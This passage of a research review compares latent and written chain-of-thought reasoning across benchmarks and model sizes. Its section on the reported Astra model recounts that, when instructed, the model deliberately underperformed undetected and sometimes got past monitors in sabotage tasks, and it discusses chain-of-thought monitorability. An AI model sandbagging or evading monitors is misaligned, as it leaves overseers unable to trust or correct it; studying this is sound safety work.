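A latent model might learn to carry out a few steps and no more. Liang and Pan tested this in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* using calculations that follow a fixed rule:

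s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 4, the model has to compute 7×9+1 = 64, which becomes 14, and then 14×4+1 = 57, which becomes 7. The problem has two hops and one intermediate value, 14.

Liang and Pan trained three-layer transformers with CODI and six latent steps. On two-hop problems, they could read the intermediate value from the latent vectors, and it affected the answer. When they replaced the first latent vector with one from a problem that had a different intermediate value but the same last input, the model gave the other problem's answer 80.1% of the time. By the sixth latent step, the same replacement had no effect, so the later steps contributed little.

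With three hops, both intermediate values usually appeared. With four or more hops, only the last one or two did, even in chains of 31 hops. On these longest chains, Liang and Pan tried from 1 to 20 latent steps and from two to seven layers, but neither change reliably made the model carry out more of the calculation. This is evidence against the idea that Coconut only needed more latent steps on Blocksworld, though it comes from a different method and a much smaller model.

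CODI can still get many long chains right, because some steps make earlier values irrelevant. Multiplying by 10 mod 50 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the solver no longer needs to know which it had. This happens whenever the multiplier shares a factor with the modulus. With a prime modulus, no nonzero multiplier does, and every earlier value continues to matter. The table gives accuracy for sequences of up to 32 numbers, together with the share of nonzero multipliers that merge values in this way:

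| Modulus | Multipliers that merge values (%) | Explicit CoT (%) | No-CoT (%) | CODI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 66 | 100.0 | 45.6 | 91.1 |
| 50 | 59 | 100.0 | 25.8 | 44.0 |
| 49 | 13 | 100.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| 47 (prime) | 0 | 90.9 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 100.0 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

CODI recovers about 84% of the gain from written reasoning with modulus 48, where most multipliers merge values, but only about a quarter with modulus 50. With the two primes in the table, it recovers 7% or less. Explicit CoT usually works well with both kinds of modulus, although its accuracy fell to 28.7% for one prime, 43.

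Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables that map 50 states to one another. CODI tracked every state for up to four hops. At seven and nine hops, it kept only the last intermediate state when some tables merged states, and none when all were reversible.

These results suggest one reason GSM8K and Blocksworld differ. GSM8K solutions average 4.3 steps, near the length at which CODI starts to drop intermediate values, and some of those steps don't depend on each other. Blocksworld plans average 9.1 moves. A move such as "Move G from E to the table" also names where the block came from, so it can be reversed and no information about the arrangement is lost. In these respects Blocksworld resembles the prime moduli, which are harder for CODI.

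The comparison is inexact because Liang and Pan give the model its operations in the question, while a Blocksworld solver has to find the moves. A solver that only needs the number of moves might not need to track every position. A value that researchers can't read from a vector may still be there in another form.

### Unlearned intermediate states

Coconut's training does not require a particular vector to represent a particular arrangement of blocks, whereas the sentence-embedding models have the next move as their target at every step.

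Liang and Pan's experiments also indicate that CODI learned to represent late intermediate values by learning to write them in traces. The values still appeared when Liang and Pan removed the loss that matches CODI's hidden states to the teacher's, but disappeared when they also removed the loss for writing out the trace.

Step-by-step targets aren't enough on their own, though. Hwang and colleagues' purely semantic model also has a target for each move, but it scored below no-CoT on Blocksworld with or without rounding.

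### Countdown

Countdown is another test that requires both exact values and search. The solver combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 19, 36, 55 and 7 and the target is 65, one solution is 55 + 36 − 7 − 19.

Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, used it to see whether additional latent vectors help as problems get harder. Their main system pairs a base model with a second network, called a coprocessor, which reads the base model's stored vectors and sends latent vectors back. They generated 262,144 training problems and tested on 1,024 others. By their formula, the number of possible combinations grows from 48 with three numbers to 960 with four and 26,880 with five. (The formula allows for two operations at each step, so the true counts are higher.)

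Accuracy fell sharply between three and five numbers for every system tested, with both GPT-2 and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. Adding latent vectors helped slightly up to about eight, and little or not at all beyond that. A single model with extra learned embeddings and no coprocessor did about as well.

The additional vectors turned out to be largely redundant. On problems with four numbers, the main directions in which one vector varied accounted for an average of 94% of the variation in another. To push the vectors apart, Coda-Forno and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

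penalty = average of cos²(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of different latent vectors

The cosine is 0 when two vectors are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. With a strong penalty, the overlap fell to 55%, and accuracy with 16 latent vectors rose from 51.1% to 62.6%. Accuracy also now improved steadily with more vectors. Before the penalty, the system had enough vectors, but its training hadn't taught it to use them for different things.

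This favours poor training over too few steps as an explanation, but only for this design. In Coconut, 16 vectors would form a longer chain of calculation than eight, but the coprocessor computes all its vectors in one pass, so the chain stays the same length. The penalty also made no consistent difference on GSM8K, where accuracy stayed at about 30%. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest this is because the curriculum they used there already assigns groups of vectors to different steps.

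The Countdown test has no explicit CoT baseline, so the fall in accuracy may not be specific to latent reasoning. Five numbers would also be harder than three for a model that writes its steps.

### Several valid plans

Hwang and colleagues ask only for the number of moves, so they don't have to judge between equally short plans. But each training trace shows only one plan, so the loss still penalizes a model for predicting a different but equally good move.

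*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes 9,132 problems with 3 to 12 blocks and an exact validator, a program that accepts any legal plan that reaches the goal. The plans have between 3 and 39 actions. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate actions, so a nine-move plan in Hwang and colleagues' format would have 18 actions.

A validator could also show where latent plans go wrong. The sentence-embedding models' vectors decode to moves, so researchers could run a model in latent-level inference, decode its vectors afterwards and find the first illegal move in each plan. If errors build up, the risk of an illegal move should rise with each step, a pattern that can't be seen by scoring only the final number.

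### Renaming the words

PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, includes versions of Blocksworld that keep the rules and change the words. In one, picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking one becomes "feast". A solver that relies only on the stated rules should do equally well on the original and the reworded version, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model was using associations with the familiar words.

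*CoreThink* (2025) summarises earlier PlanBench results, in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did much better than ordinary language models but still fell well short of solving every problem. *CoreThink* takes this as a sign of fundamental limits, but the scores come from an earlier generation of models and are outdated. Those models also reason in text, so their scores don't bear on latent steps. Training on the task makes a large difference too, since even GPT-2 solves 84.3% of seven-block problems after learning from written plans.

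Renaming would help compare latent and written reasoning because it changes the wording of the problems but not the length or structure of the plans. Each problem would need its own new words, explained in the question, because a model trained on thousands of problems could learn a fixed set. If Coconut stayed near no-CoT on both the original and renamed problems while explicit CoT kept its lead, familiar wording could not be the cause of the gap.

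### Separating the causes

There is little evidence on latent models in Blocksworld, and almost all of it comes from one study with one base model, 380 test problems and a Coconut baseline whose number of latent steps is unknown. The sentence-embedding models differ from that baseline in several ways at once, including the number of vectors, the targets for each step and how they stop. Because these models succeeded, a lack of rounding is unlikely to explain the baseline's poor result, but we can't tell whether the cause was too few steps or poor training.

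An experiment that could do so would train GPT-2 on the same Blocksworld traces with 3, 6, 9 or 12 latent steps, with and without a target for each step. Versions with targets could also run with each vector turned into a written move and back. Rounding would have to wait for those versions, because Coconut's ordinary vectors need not correspond to moves. The three explanations predict different results:

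| Cause | More latent steps | A target for each step | Rounding each step to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors carried forward | no gain, or a loss | small gain | gain that grows with plan length |
| Too few latent steps | large gain on long plans | small gain | little change |
| Unlearned intermediate states | little change | large gain | little change |

Another version would list the moves in the question and ask only for the final arrangement of the blocks. If Coconut did well on this version but still failed on the original, its difficulty would be finding the plan. If it failed on both, it couldn't keep track of the blocks even when it was given the moves.

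Hwang and colleagues' results may already contain part of the answer. Splitting them by plan length would show whether Coconut beats no-CoT on plans of three or four moves but only matches it on longer ones.

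## Whether CommonsenseQA tests multi-step reasoning

Coconut and explicit CoT score closer to each other on CommonsenseQA than on any of the other three benchmarks. With GPT-2, Coconut scores 34.0% and explicit CoT 35.7%. Latent steps may be about as effective as a written rationale here. But the scores would also be close if the questions needed little step-by-step reasoning, because it wouldn't matter how a model carried out its steps.

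### A narrow range between the baselines

The no-CoT baseline scores 23.3%, and guessing among five options gives 20%. On Hwang and colleagues' 611 test questions, the baseline gets about 142 right, only about 20 more than guessing would. Explicit CoT gets about 218 right and Coconut about 208.

Many of these right answers are probably luck. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then:

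accuracy = k + (1 − k)/5

| GPT-2 model | Accuracy (%) | Implied share known (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| Coconut | 34.0 | 17.5 |
| Explicit CoT | 35.7 | 19.6 |
| Best sentence-embedding model | 40.3 | 25.4 |

By this estimate, explicit CoT knows about 120 of the 611 answers and owes nearly 100 more to luck. (The split is too neat, since a model can also rule out some options and guess among the others.)

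With this few questions, two equally good models can easily score five points apart by chance. Explicit CoT scores only 12.4 points above no-CoT, so the test can distinguish a model that learned almost nothing from one that matches explicit CoT, but it can't place a model precisely between them. Coconut's 86% share of the gain is therefore a rough figure.

The best sentence-embedding model's 4.6-point lead is no more reliable, because Hwang and colleagues checked such models on the test set every 10 epochs for 300 epochs and reported the best result. Even a reliable lead wouldn't be evidence for latent steps, because that model turned each step into words.

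They also trained GPT-2 models of 345 and 775 million parameters on CommonsenseQA, where explicit CoT improves clearly with size. They report that their sentence model, reasoning only in vectors, performs about as well as explicit CoT and sometimes better. (This is the anchored version according to the text, but the unanchored one according to the chart's caption.) But they found that larger models were more sensitive to training settings, which often widened the gap with explicit CoT.

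Yerram and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scores well above chance. CODI scored 77.1% with six latent steps, and explicit CoT scored 74.4% with about 79 written tokens. Yerram and colleagues suggest that CODI can drop filler words and keep the associations that matter for the answer. Alternatively, the latent steps may do little, and the model may answer from knowledge it already had or learned in training. The comparison lacks a no-CoT baseline, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

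Latent reasoning that only matches the accuracy of written chain-of-thought can still be useful, because it takes less computation. For the smallest GPT-2, Hwang and colleagues put the computation per CommonsenseQA question at 10 billion arithmetic operations with latent steps and 26 billion with written ones. But a model that answered immediately would use even less, so the saving matters only if the latent steps help.

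### Where written steps help

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found good evidence that written steps add little on this kind of question. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, they searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared written steps with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 experiments. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

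They then ran 14 language models on 20 datasets. Telling a model to think step by step raised GSM8K scores by up to 66.9 points but made little or no difference on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. For a maths problem, the model first wrote a plan as a short Python program. Then the model answered directly, the model worked through the program in text, or an interpreter ran it. Most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, and the interpreter usually did better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly with carrying out operations and tracking the results. The question about the kissing couple requires almost none of this once the solver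 sees that "trust" fits.

These were 2024 models that wrote their steps when prompted, so the results don't show what training on rationales can add. More recent work on latent models found a similar divide. Yerram and colleagues packed several trace tokens into each vector. This caused errors in arithmetic, but on CommonsenseQA the method scored 70.7% with two tokens per vector and 71.0% with five, even though the traces could become garbled. One trace, about where to put a glass after drinking from it, starts sensibly but ends in fragments such as "is it for the for".

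### What the rationales teach

Sprague and colleagues found that written steps hardly help on CommonsenseQA, yet such steps raise GPT-2's score from 23.3% to 35.7%. The difference may come from the training. Sprague and colleagues prompted models that already contained a good deal of knowledge, whereas GPT-2 was trained on about 8,500 rationales written by GPT-4o, which contains far more knowledge than GPT-2.

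Li and colleagues print an example from a similar set released by Shen and colleagues. The question is what Google Maps and other GPS services have replaced, and the options are "united states", "mexico", "countryside", "atlas" and "oceans". The rationale starts with the claim that these services have largely replaced paper maps and atlases, then rules out the other options and ends with "the best answer is D: atlas".

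Training on this text could help in ways that have little to do with reasoning at test time. The text contains a fact that a small GPT-2 may not know, while the no-CoT baseline is given only the right option. If a test question is also about maps, the fact could help any model trained on the text, whether it writes steps, reasons latently or answers immediately.

It also teaches the model to state its answer in the first sentence, before the final answer. Once the model has written "the best answer is D: atlas", it only needs to copy the letter. Its score then measures how well it chose "atlas" after almost no written reasoning.

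CODI has a related problem. On GSM8K, omitting the last written step keeps its teacher from copying the result, but that wouldn't be enough here because "atlases" is already in the first sentence. The latent steps may therefore learn to match a teacher that copies the answer, and CODI's high score with Qwen doesn't rule this out.

Three more baselines would separate these effects. One model could train on the rationales but answer without writing one, as in the three-mode design that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used for GSM8K and ProsQA. Another could train on the facts from the rationales as separate sentences, not paired with the questions. If either scored about 35%, GPT-2's gain would come from the training text. A third could train on rationales that don't mention the right option before the last sentence, which would show how much explicit CoT gains from naming the answer early.

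### Which latent steps change the answer

Li and colleagues, in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether CommonsenseQA answers depend on particular latent steps. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, the 1-billion-parameter Llama and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, all with six latent steps. For each question, they replaced one latent vector with zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and checked whether the answer changed.

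On CommonsenseQA, this intervention usually changed fewer than 10% of answers, while on GSM8K several models changed 10% to 20% or more. The answer format explains little of the difference. A model that lost all its information would still repeat its earlier answer by chance about a fifth of the time on CommonsenseQA, so up to 80% of answers could have changed. Some steps, often those in the middle, mattered more than others. Stronger base models changed fewer answers.

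A low rate for single steps doesn't show that all six are unnecessary, since the other five may hold the same information. Replacing all six together would be a stricter test. Zeros are also unlike anything the model normally produces, but when Li and colleagues replaced steps with averages or random noise instead, using CODI on Llama, the same steps stood out.

They also stopped the models after one to six latent steps and recorded when the right answer first appeared. On CommonsenseQA, if a model ever got a question right, it usually did so within the first few steps. On GSM8K, models often kept getting additional questions right up to the sixth step.

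This measure is generous on a test with five options, because it counts a question as solved from the first stop where the model gives the right answer, even if its answer later changes. A model that guessed at random at each of six stops would "solve" 74% of the questions (1 − 0.8⁶). Real answers vary much less between stops, but some of the early rise could be luck. The first stop also comes after one latent step, so the measure can't show how many questions the model could answer without any.

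Hwang and colleagues decoded the hidden states of individual layers in their sentence models into sentences for the question about taking a bus to work. The official answer is "commute", and "A person spends time commuting to work" appeared before the model had finished its first step. They note that the right answer often appears early. GPT-4o rated the decoded steps lower than those of explicit CoT, especially for sound reasoning. The two kinds of model have similar accuracy, so a model can evidently do as well on these questions with worse reasoning.

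### Exchanging steps between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer MMLU questions using either written steps or five Coconut steps, then randomly swapped the steps between questions.

| Base model | Written steps: accuracy before / after (%) | Answers changed (%) | Latent steps: accuracy before / after (%) | Answers changed (%) |
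|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 / 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 / 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 / 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 / 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 / 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 / 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 / 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 / 71.0 | 23.1 |

(LLaMA 2's 75.2% is the same as Qwen's and nearly twice its own latent score, so it may be an error.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning. That is a reasonable reading of the latent scores, but the steps do have some effect. With LLaMA 3, about one answer in six changed, although the gains and losses cancelled out.

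But these models learned to use latent steps on ProntoQA, the logic test about invented categories, and not on exam questions, so it isn't surprising that the steps carried little information about MMLU questions. If most MMLU questions don't need written steps either, as the equals-sign result suggests, a model would gain little from latent ones. The swap therefore can't show what latent steps do in a model trained for a task that needs them. On maths, Ouali and colleagues found that setting FLaRe's latent vectors to zero does lower its accuracy.

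The written scores don't show that written steps are necessary. A rationale from another question probably ends by naming an answer. MMLU has four options, so a model that copied that answer would be right about a quarter of the time, which is close to Falcon's 23.7%. The swap shows that the wrong rationale can mislead a model, even on a question it could have answered without one.

### Training with a biased answer or a hint

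Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts, this time by training LLaMA 3 8B directly on the tasks. In the first experiment, they rearranged the MMLU training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time, but left the test questions balanced. Accuracy fell slightly. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original data.

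The second experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. GPT-4o wrote a passage full of information related to the answer, without stating it, and the passage went before the question. For instance, a question about who is president might follow a remark that Trump recently visited China. A model trained without such passages scored slightly above 60% whether or not the test included them. A model trained with them scored as follows:

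| Passage in the test question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hints at the right answer | close to 100% |
| None | 13% |
| Hints at a wrong answer | close to 0% |

Coconut can clearly learn to follow a hint and ignore the question. It is much less clear whether latent steps make this more likely, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a separate explicit CoT model on the same data. If C is the correct answer in three out of four training examples, always choosing C when in doubt is a sensible strategy for any model.

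They cite the timing as evidence. After the first epoch, which used only written steps, the model gave the hint's wrong answer on 20% of test questions with a misleading passage. From the second epoch, when latent steps were introduced, it did so on nearly 100%. But by then the model had also seen the hints twice as many times. An explicit CoT model trained for all six epochs might have reached a similar rate.

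### StrategyQA

StrategyQA's ordinary-language questions come closer to requiring several steps than CommonsenseQA's do. It has 2,780 yes-or-no questions, and the solver must work out the steps for each. To answer whether Aristotle used a laptop, for example, one has to know roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then compare the dates. Sprague and colleagues found a significant gain from written steps in 10 of their 14 models. They still expect the benefit to be small, because each step is easy to carry out.

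Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Post-Training Refinement of Latent Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that Coconut with GPT-2 gains 2.63 points on StrategyQA when they adjust its latent vectors at test time, which takes it above explicit CoT. The method blends each new vector with the previous one. It then moves the result in the direction from a weaker saved version of the model towards a stronger one. (As printed, the formula for this move has the opposite sign, perhaps by mistake.)

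The gain is small for a yes-or-no test. It would amount to six answers on the 229 StrategyQA test questions that Li and colleagues use. Wang and colleagues say in one place that their scores are averages over three random seeds and in another that every experiment used seed 0. Explicit CoT also had no help comparable to the two extra versions of the model, so its lower score doesn't show that written steps are worse for these questions.

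*Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly updates its hidden states before answering. Without these updates, it scored lowest of all variants on two other open-language tests: 34.8% on HotpotQA and 58.1% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Letting the model decide how many updates to make worked better than a fixed scheme. This suggests that extra latent computation can help outside maths and logic, but these updates need not correspond to steps of an argument.

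Li and colleagues looked for multi-step reasoning on StrategyQA by testing whether a model keeps both answers open. They chose questions on which repeated runs gave both yes and no, then recorded the smaller of the two probabilities after each latent step, which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and near 0 when it has settled. This value was low from the start when they measured it through the model's normal answer format. A separate probe of the hidden states gave much higher values until the last step. The probe may have found alternatives that don't appear in the output, but a probe that read the hidden states poorly would also give probabilities near 0.5.

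### What an open-language test would need

Suppose a bakery sells out of rye bread by ten. Ana's bus reaches the village at nine on Saturdays and at half past ten on other days. Can she buy rye bread on Tuesday? The solver has to work out when Tuesday's bus arrives, compare that time with ten o'clock, and know that a shop can't sell what it has run out of. Changing "Tuesday" to "Saturday" changes the answer from no to yes.

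Questions like this avoid several of CommonsenseQA's problems. The text supplies the particular facts, so a model can't score higher just because it learned more about the world from its rationales. If a question relies on outside facts, researchers could first test the model on each fact separately and keep only the questions whose facts it knows. They could also give credit only when the model answers both versions correctly, so that a model that ignores the day would get none.

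Two steps are probably too few to test multi-step reasoning, because a model may combine them in a single pass while reading, as GPT-2 seems to do on ProsQA. The chains would have to be long enough that a model trained on the same traces does no better than guessing when it answers immediately. Explicit CoT would also have to do well on them, because otherwise a low latent score could not be attributed to the latent steps. The traces should name the answer only in their last sentence, and CODI's teacher should not see that sentence.

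## Whether results from small models carry over to large ones

A larger model may need no written steps to answer a question that GPT-2 can answer only with them. Results from small models therefore may not hold for large ones. The gap between latent and written reasoning already changes considerably between GPT-2 and models about ten times its size.

### Written reasoning catches up on ProsQA

On ProsQA, Coconut beats explicit CoT by 14 to 24 points with GPT-2, but by at most 9 points with models of at least a billion parameters. SmolLM2, which appears in the table, is a family of small open models.

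| Experiment | Base model | Explicit CoT (%) | Coconut (%) | Coconut's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | 77.5 | 97.0 | 19.5 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | GPT-2 | 74.2 | 98.0 | 23.8 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 95.2 | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-2 | 81.0 | 97.8 | 16.8 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 90.6 | 99.4 | 8.8 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 13.7 |
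| | SmolLM2, 135 million | 72.7 | 93.3 | 20.6 |
| | SmolLM2, 360 million | 85.0 | 98.7 | 13.7 |
| | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 98.3 | 100.0 | 1.7 |

Coconut's lead shrinks because explicit CoT improves, while Coconut is already near 100% with GPT-2. Any gap in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, so it helps to compare errors as well. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiment, explicit CoT makes about 13 times as many errors as Coconut with GPT-2 and twice as many with Llama. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the ratio rises from about 9 with GPT-2 to about 16 with Llama. But Coconut with Llama gets only three of the 500 questions wrong there, so one or two more mistakes would change the ratio a lot. ProsQA is too easy for these models to show whether Coconut keeps a relative advantage.

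Scores depend on more than parameter count. GPT-2 and the smallest SmolLM2 are about the same size, but SmolLM2 scores 12.6 points lower with explicit CoT. The four explicit CoT scores for GPT-2 also differ by up to 11 points, so the training setup matters.

Removing Coconut's latent steps hardly changes its ProsQA scores, so its lead, whether large or small, comes mostly from how the models were trained. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, even a no-CoT model scores 87.8% on ProsQA.

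### Coconut on larger Llama models

On GSM8K, Coconut also gains less over no-CoT as models grow. Hao and colleagues tried it on two larger Llama models, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe on a smaller one:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | No-CoT | Coconut | Coconut's gain | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Hao) | 16.5 | 34.1 | 17.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 (Dilgren) | 16.8 | 33.1 | 16.3 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion (Dilgren) | 30.1 | 35.7 | 5.6 | 59.4 |
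| Llama 3.2, 3 billion (Hao) | 26.0 | 31.7 | 5.7 | |
| Llama 3, 8 billion (Hao) | 42.2 | 43.6 | 1.4 | |

The 1.4-point gain with the largest model is about 18 more correct answers out of 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance. The other gains are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

Hao and colleagues used a lighter version of their method on the larger models. They replaced each written step with one latent step instead of two, although two had worked better with GPT-2. They also trained the larger models for fewer epochs, with three in the first stage and one in each later stage, compared with six and three for GPT-2.

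The larger models seem to have been undertrained, judging by their scores. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scores lower with Coconut than GPT-2 does, though GPT-2 has about a twenty-fifth as many parameters. Its no-CoT score is also lower than the one Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Hao and colleagues give no explicit CoT score for either of the larger models, so their experiment can't show how much written steps would have improved the results.

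Dilgren and Wiegreffe's scores do allow that comparison. Coconut's recovered share, the part of the gain from written steps that it achieves, falls from 66% with GPT-2 to 19% with Llama. CODI, trained on the same data, matches explicit CoT with GPT-2 and still recovers 88% with Llama. Most of Coconut's loss therefore seems to come from Coconut's own training and not from latent steps in general. (Shen and colleagues got 45.3% for Coconut with the same Llama, nearly ten points more, which also points to training.)

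### Harder to use, or less needed?

Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to latent steps is harder for larger models because they have had so much pretraining on language. During pretraining, every input vector stands for a single token, so these models may have difficulty using a hidden state that doesn't stand for any particular token.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for this difficulty in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They used Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and makes each next input an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities for those tokens. Every 50 steps, they replaced the average with the embedding of the most likely token and compared the hidden states that the two inputs produced. These were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

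That is weak evidence that the model ignores the less likely tokens, because they had very little weight to begin with. The average mixture was about as uneven as one with 96% of the weight on one token and 4% on another. The paper's test with equal mixtures is more convincing. Those mixtures also collapsed to a few tokens in the last layers of Pythia-1B.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with GPT-2's vector length from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, and report 91.2% with latent steps and 34.1% without. A pretrained GPT-2 with the same depth and vector length barely needs its latent steps, so pretraining could explain the difference. However, they found that a 12-layer model with shorter vectors, also trained from scratch, barely needed its latent steps either, so vector length matters too. They also found that small models first trained on written traces still formed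 mixtures. If learning from text does prevent mixtures, it seems to take much more text than that.

Alternatively, stronger models may need less help. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence for this relationship.

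This explanation fits the ProsQA results, where the no-CoT score rises from 76.0% with GPT-2 to 87.8% with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, leaving less room for any kind of reasoning step to improve it. It doesn't fit the GSM8K results, at least at this size. Written steps add 24.8 points with GPT-2 and 29.3 with Llama, so Llama has more to gain from reasoning steps, but Coconut still adds less with Llama than with GPT-2.

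Distinguishing the two explanations requires varying the difficulty of the problems as well as the model, because under both, Coconut's gain would fall as pretraining increases. Researchers could take several checkpoints from a single pretraining run, such as Pythia's, and give each one problems just long enough that its no-CoT version scores 20%. They would train explicit CoT and Coconut on the same traces with the same schedule. If stronger models only need less help, Coconut should recover about the same share of explicit CoT's gain over no-CoT at every checkpoint. If pretraining makes vectors harder to use, that share should fall at later checkpoints.

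Poor training explains the present GSM8K results better than either model size or heavy pretraining. CODI recovers most of the gain from explicit CoT with the smaller Llama model, and LOTUS comes within two points of explicit CoT with the 3-billion-parameter one. Both models had the same heavy pretraining as the models on which Coconut did badly.

### Models pretrained with repeated layers

If ordinary pretraining is an obstacle, one remedy is to build the extra computation into pretraining. Huginn and Ouro, two looped models, do this by repeating layers.

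Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters and learned from 800 billion tokens. Two layers turn the text into vectors e, a block R of four layers runs r times, and two final layers produce the next token:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

The starting state s₀ is random noise, and each repeat receives e again so that the model keeps access to the text. In training, r varies at random around an average of 32. At r = 32, each token passes through 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on general knowledge, common sense, code and mathematics, including GSM8K. Accuracy on easier tests soon levelled off as repeats were added, while accuracy on GSM8K kept improving for longer.

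*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model runs its whole stack of layers up to four times and learns when to stop. On a range of tests, including GSM8K, the two models match standard models with up to 12 billion parameters.

Comparing Ouro with standard models helps show whether repeated layers are a good use of parameters, while comparing a latent model such as Coconut with explicit CoT fine-tuned on the same traces helps show whether latent steps can replace text. Four passes through Ouro's 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation per token as one pass through 10 billion, so Ouro saves more memory than computation. The standard models also learned from different data. Both kinds of model can write out their steps on GSM8K, so Ouro's score measures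 loops combined with written reasoning.

To help answer the first question, researchers could run the same looped model with one to four loops, with and without written steps. If four loops without written steps performed as well as one loop with them, the extra loops would be substituting for the written steps.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to the summary in Hashim (2026), *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping.

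Public discussion has often run together three things that need separating:

| | What happens | Is the reasoning written? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers | the same layers process each position several times | it can be, because the model still produces a token after each set of repeats |
| Unwritten reasoning | any model works out part of an answer inside its layers | not that part |
| Coconut-style steps | the last hidden state replaces a token as the next input | not during those steps |

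The report concerns repeated layers. Neither Hashim's summary of it nor OpenAI's public statements describe Coconut-style steps. More layers per token could still increase unwritten reasoning, because the model can do more reasoning before it has to produce any text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. In December, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

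Coconut increases depth by much more than a factor of two. In GPT-2, a token passes through 12 layers, and doubling the depth would make 24. With six latent steps, Coconut makes seven passes in sequence, or 84 layers, before the first token of the answer. If Pachocki's figure covers all of Astra's repeats, Astra must still write down intermediate results on long problems. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio to a number of layers.

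OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, says that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", an earlier model. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research.

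None of this shows that looping caused the decline, because Astra's training also differs from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make a model better at controlling its written reasoning.

### Measuring reasoning that a model doesn't write

Outsiders can't remove latent vectors or switch off loops in a closed model such as Astra. They can only ask it questions that normally take several steps and make it answer immediately.

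*Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) tests reasoning that a model does not write out by having it choose the language of its reply. In one item, the model must respond to an unrelated task in another language, such as German, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The first word of the reply shows which condition the model judged to be true, so it has no chance to write out the sums. The correct language is never English. The test has 2,000 questions in eight areas, from arithmetic to moral judgement, and presents each in two orders, for 4,000 items.

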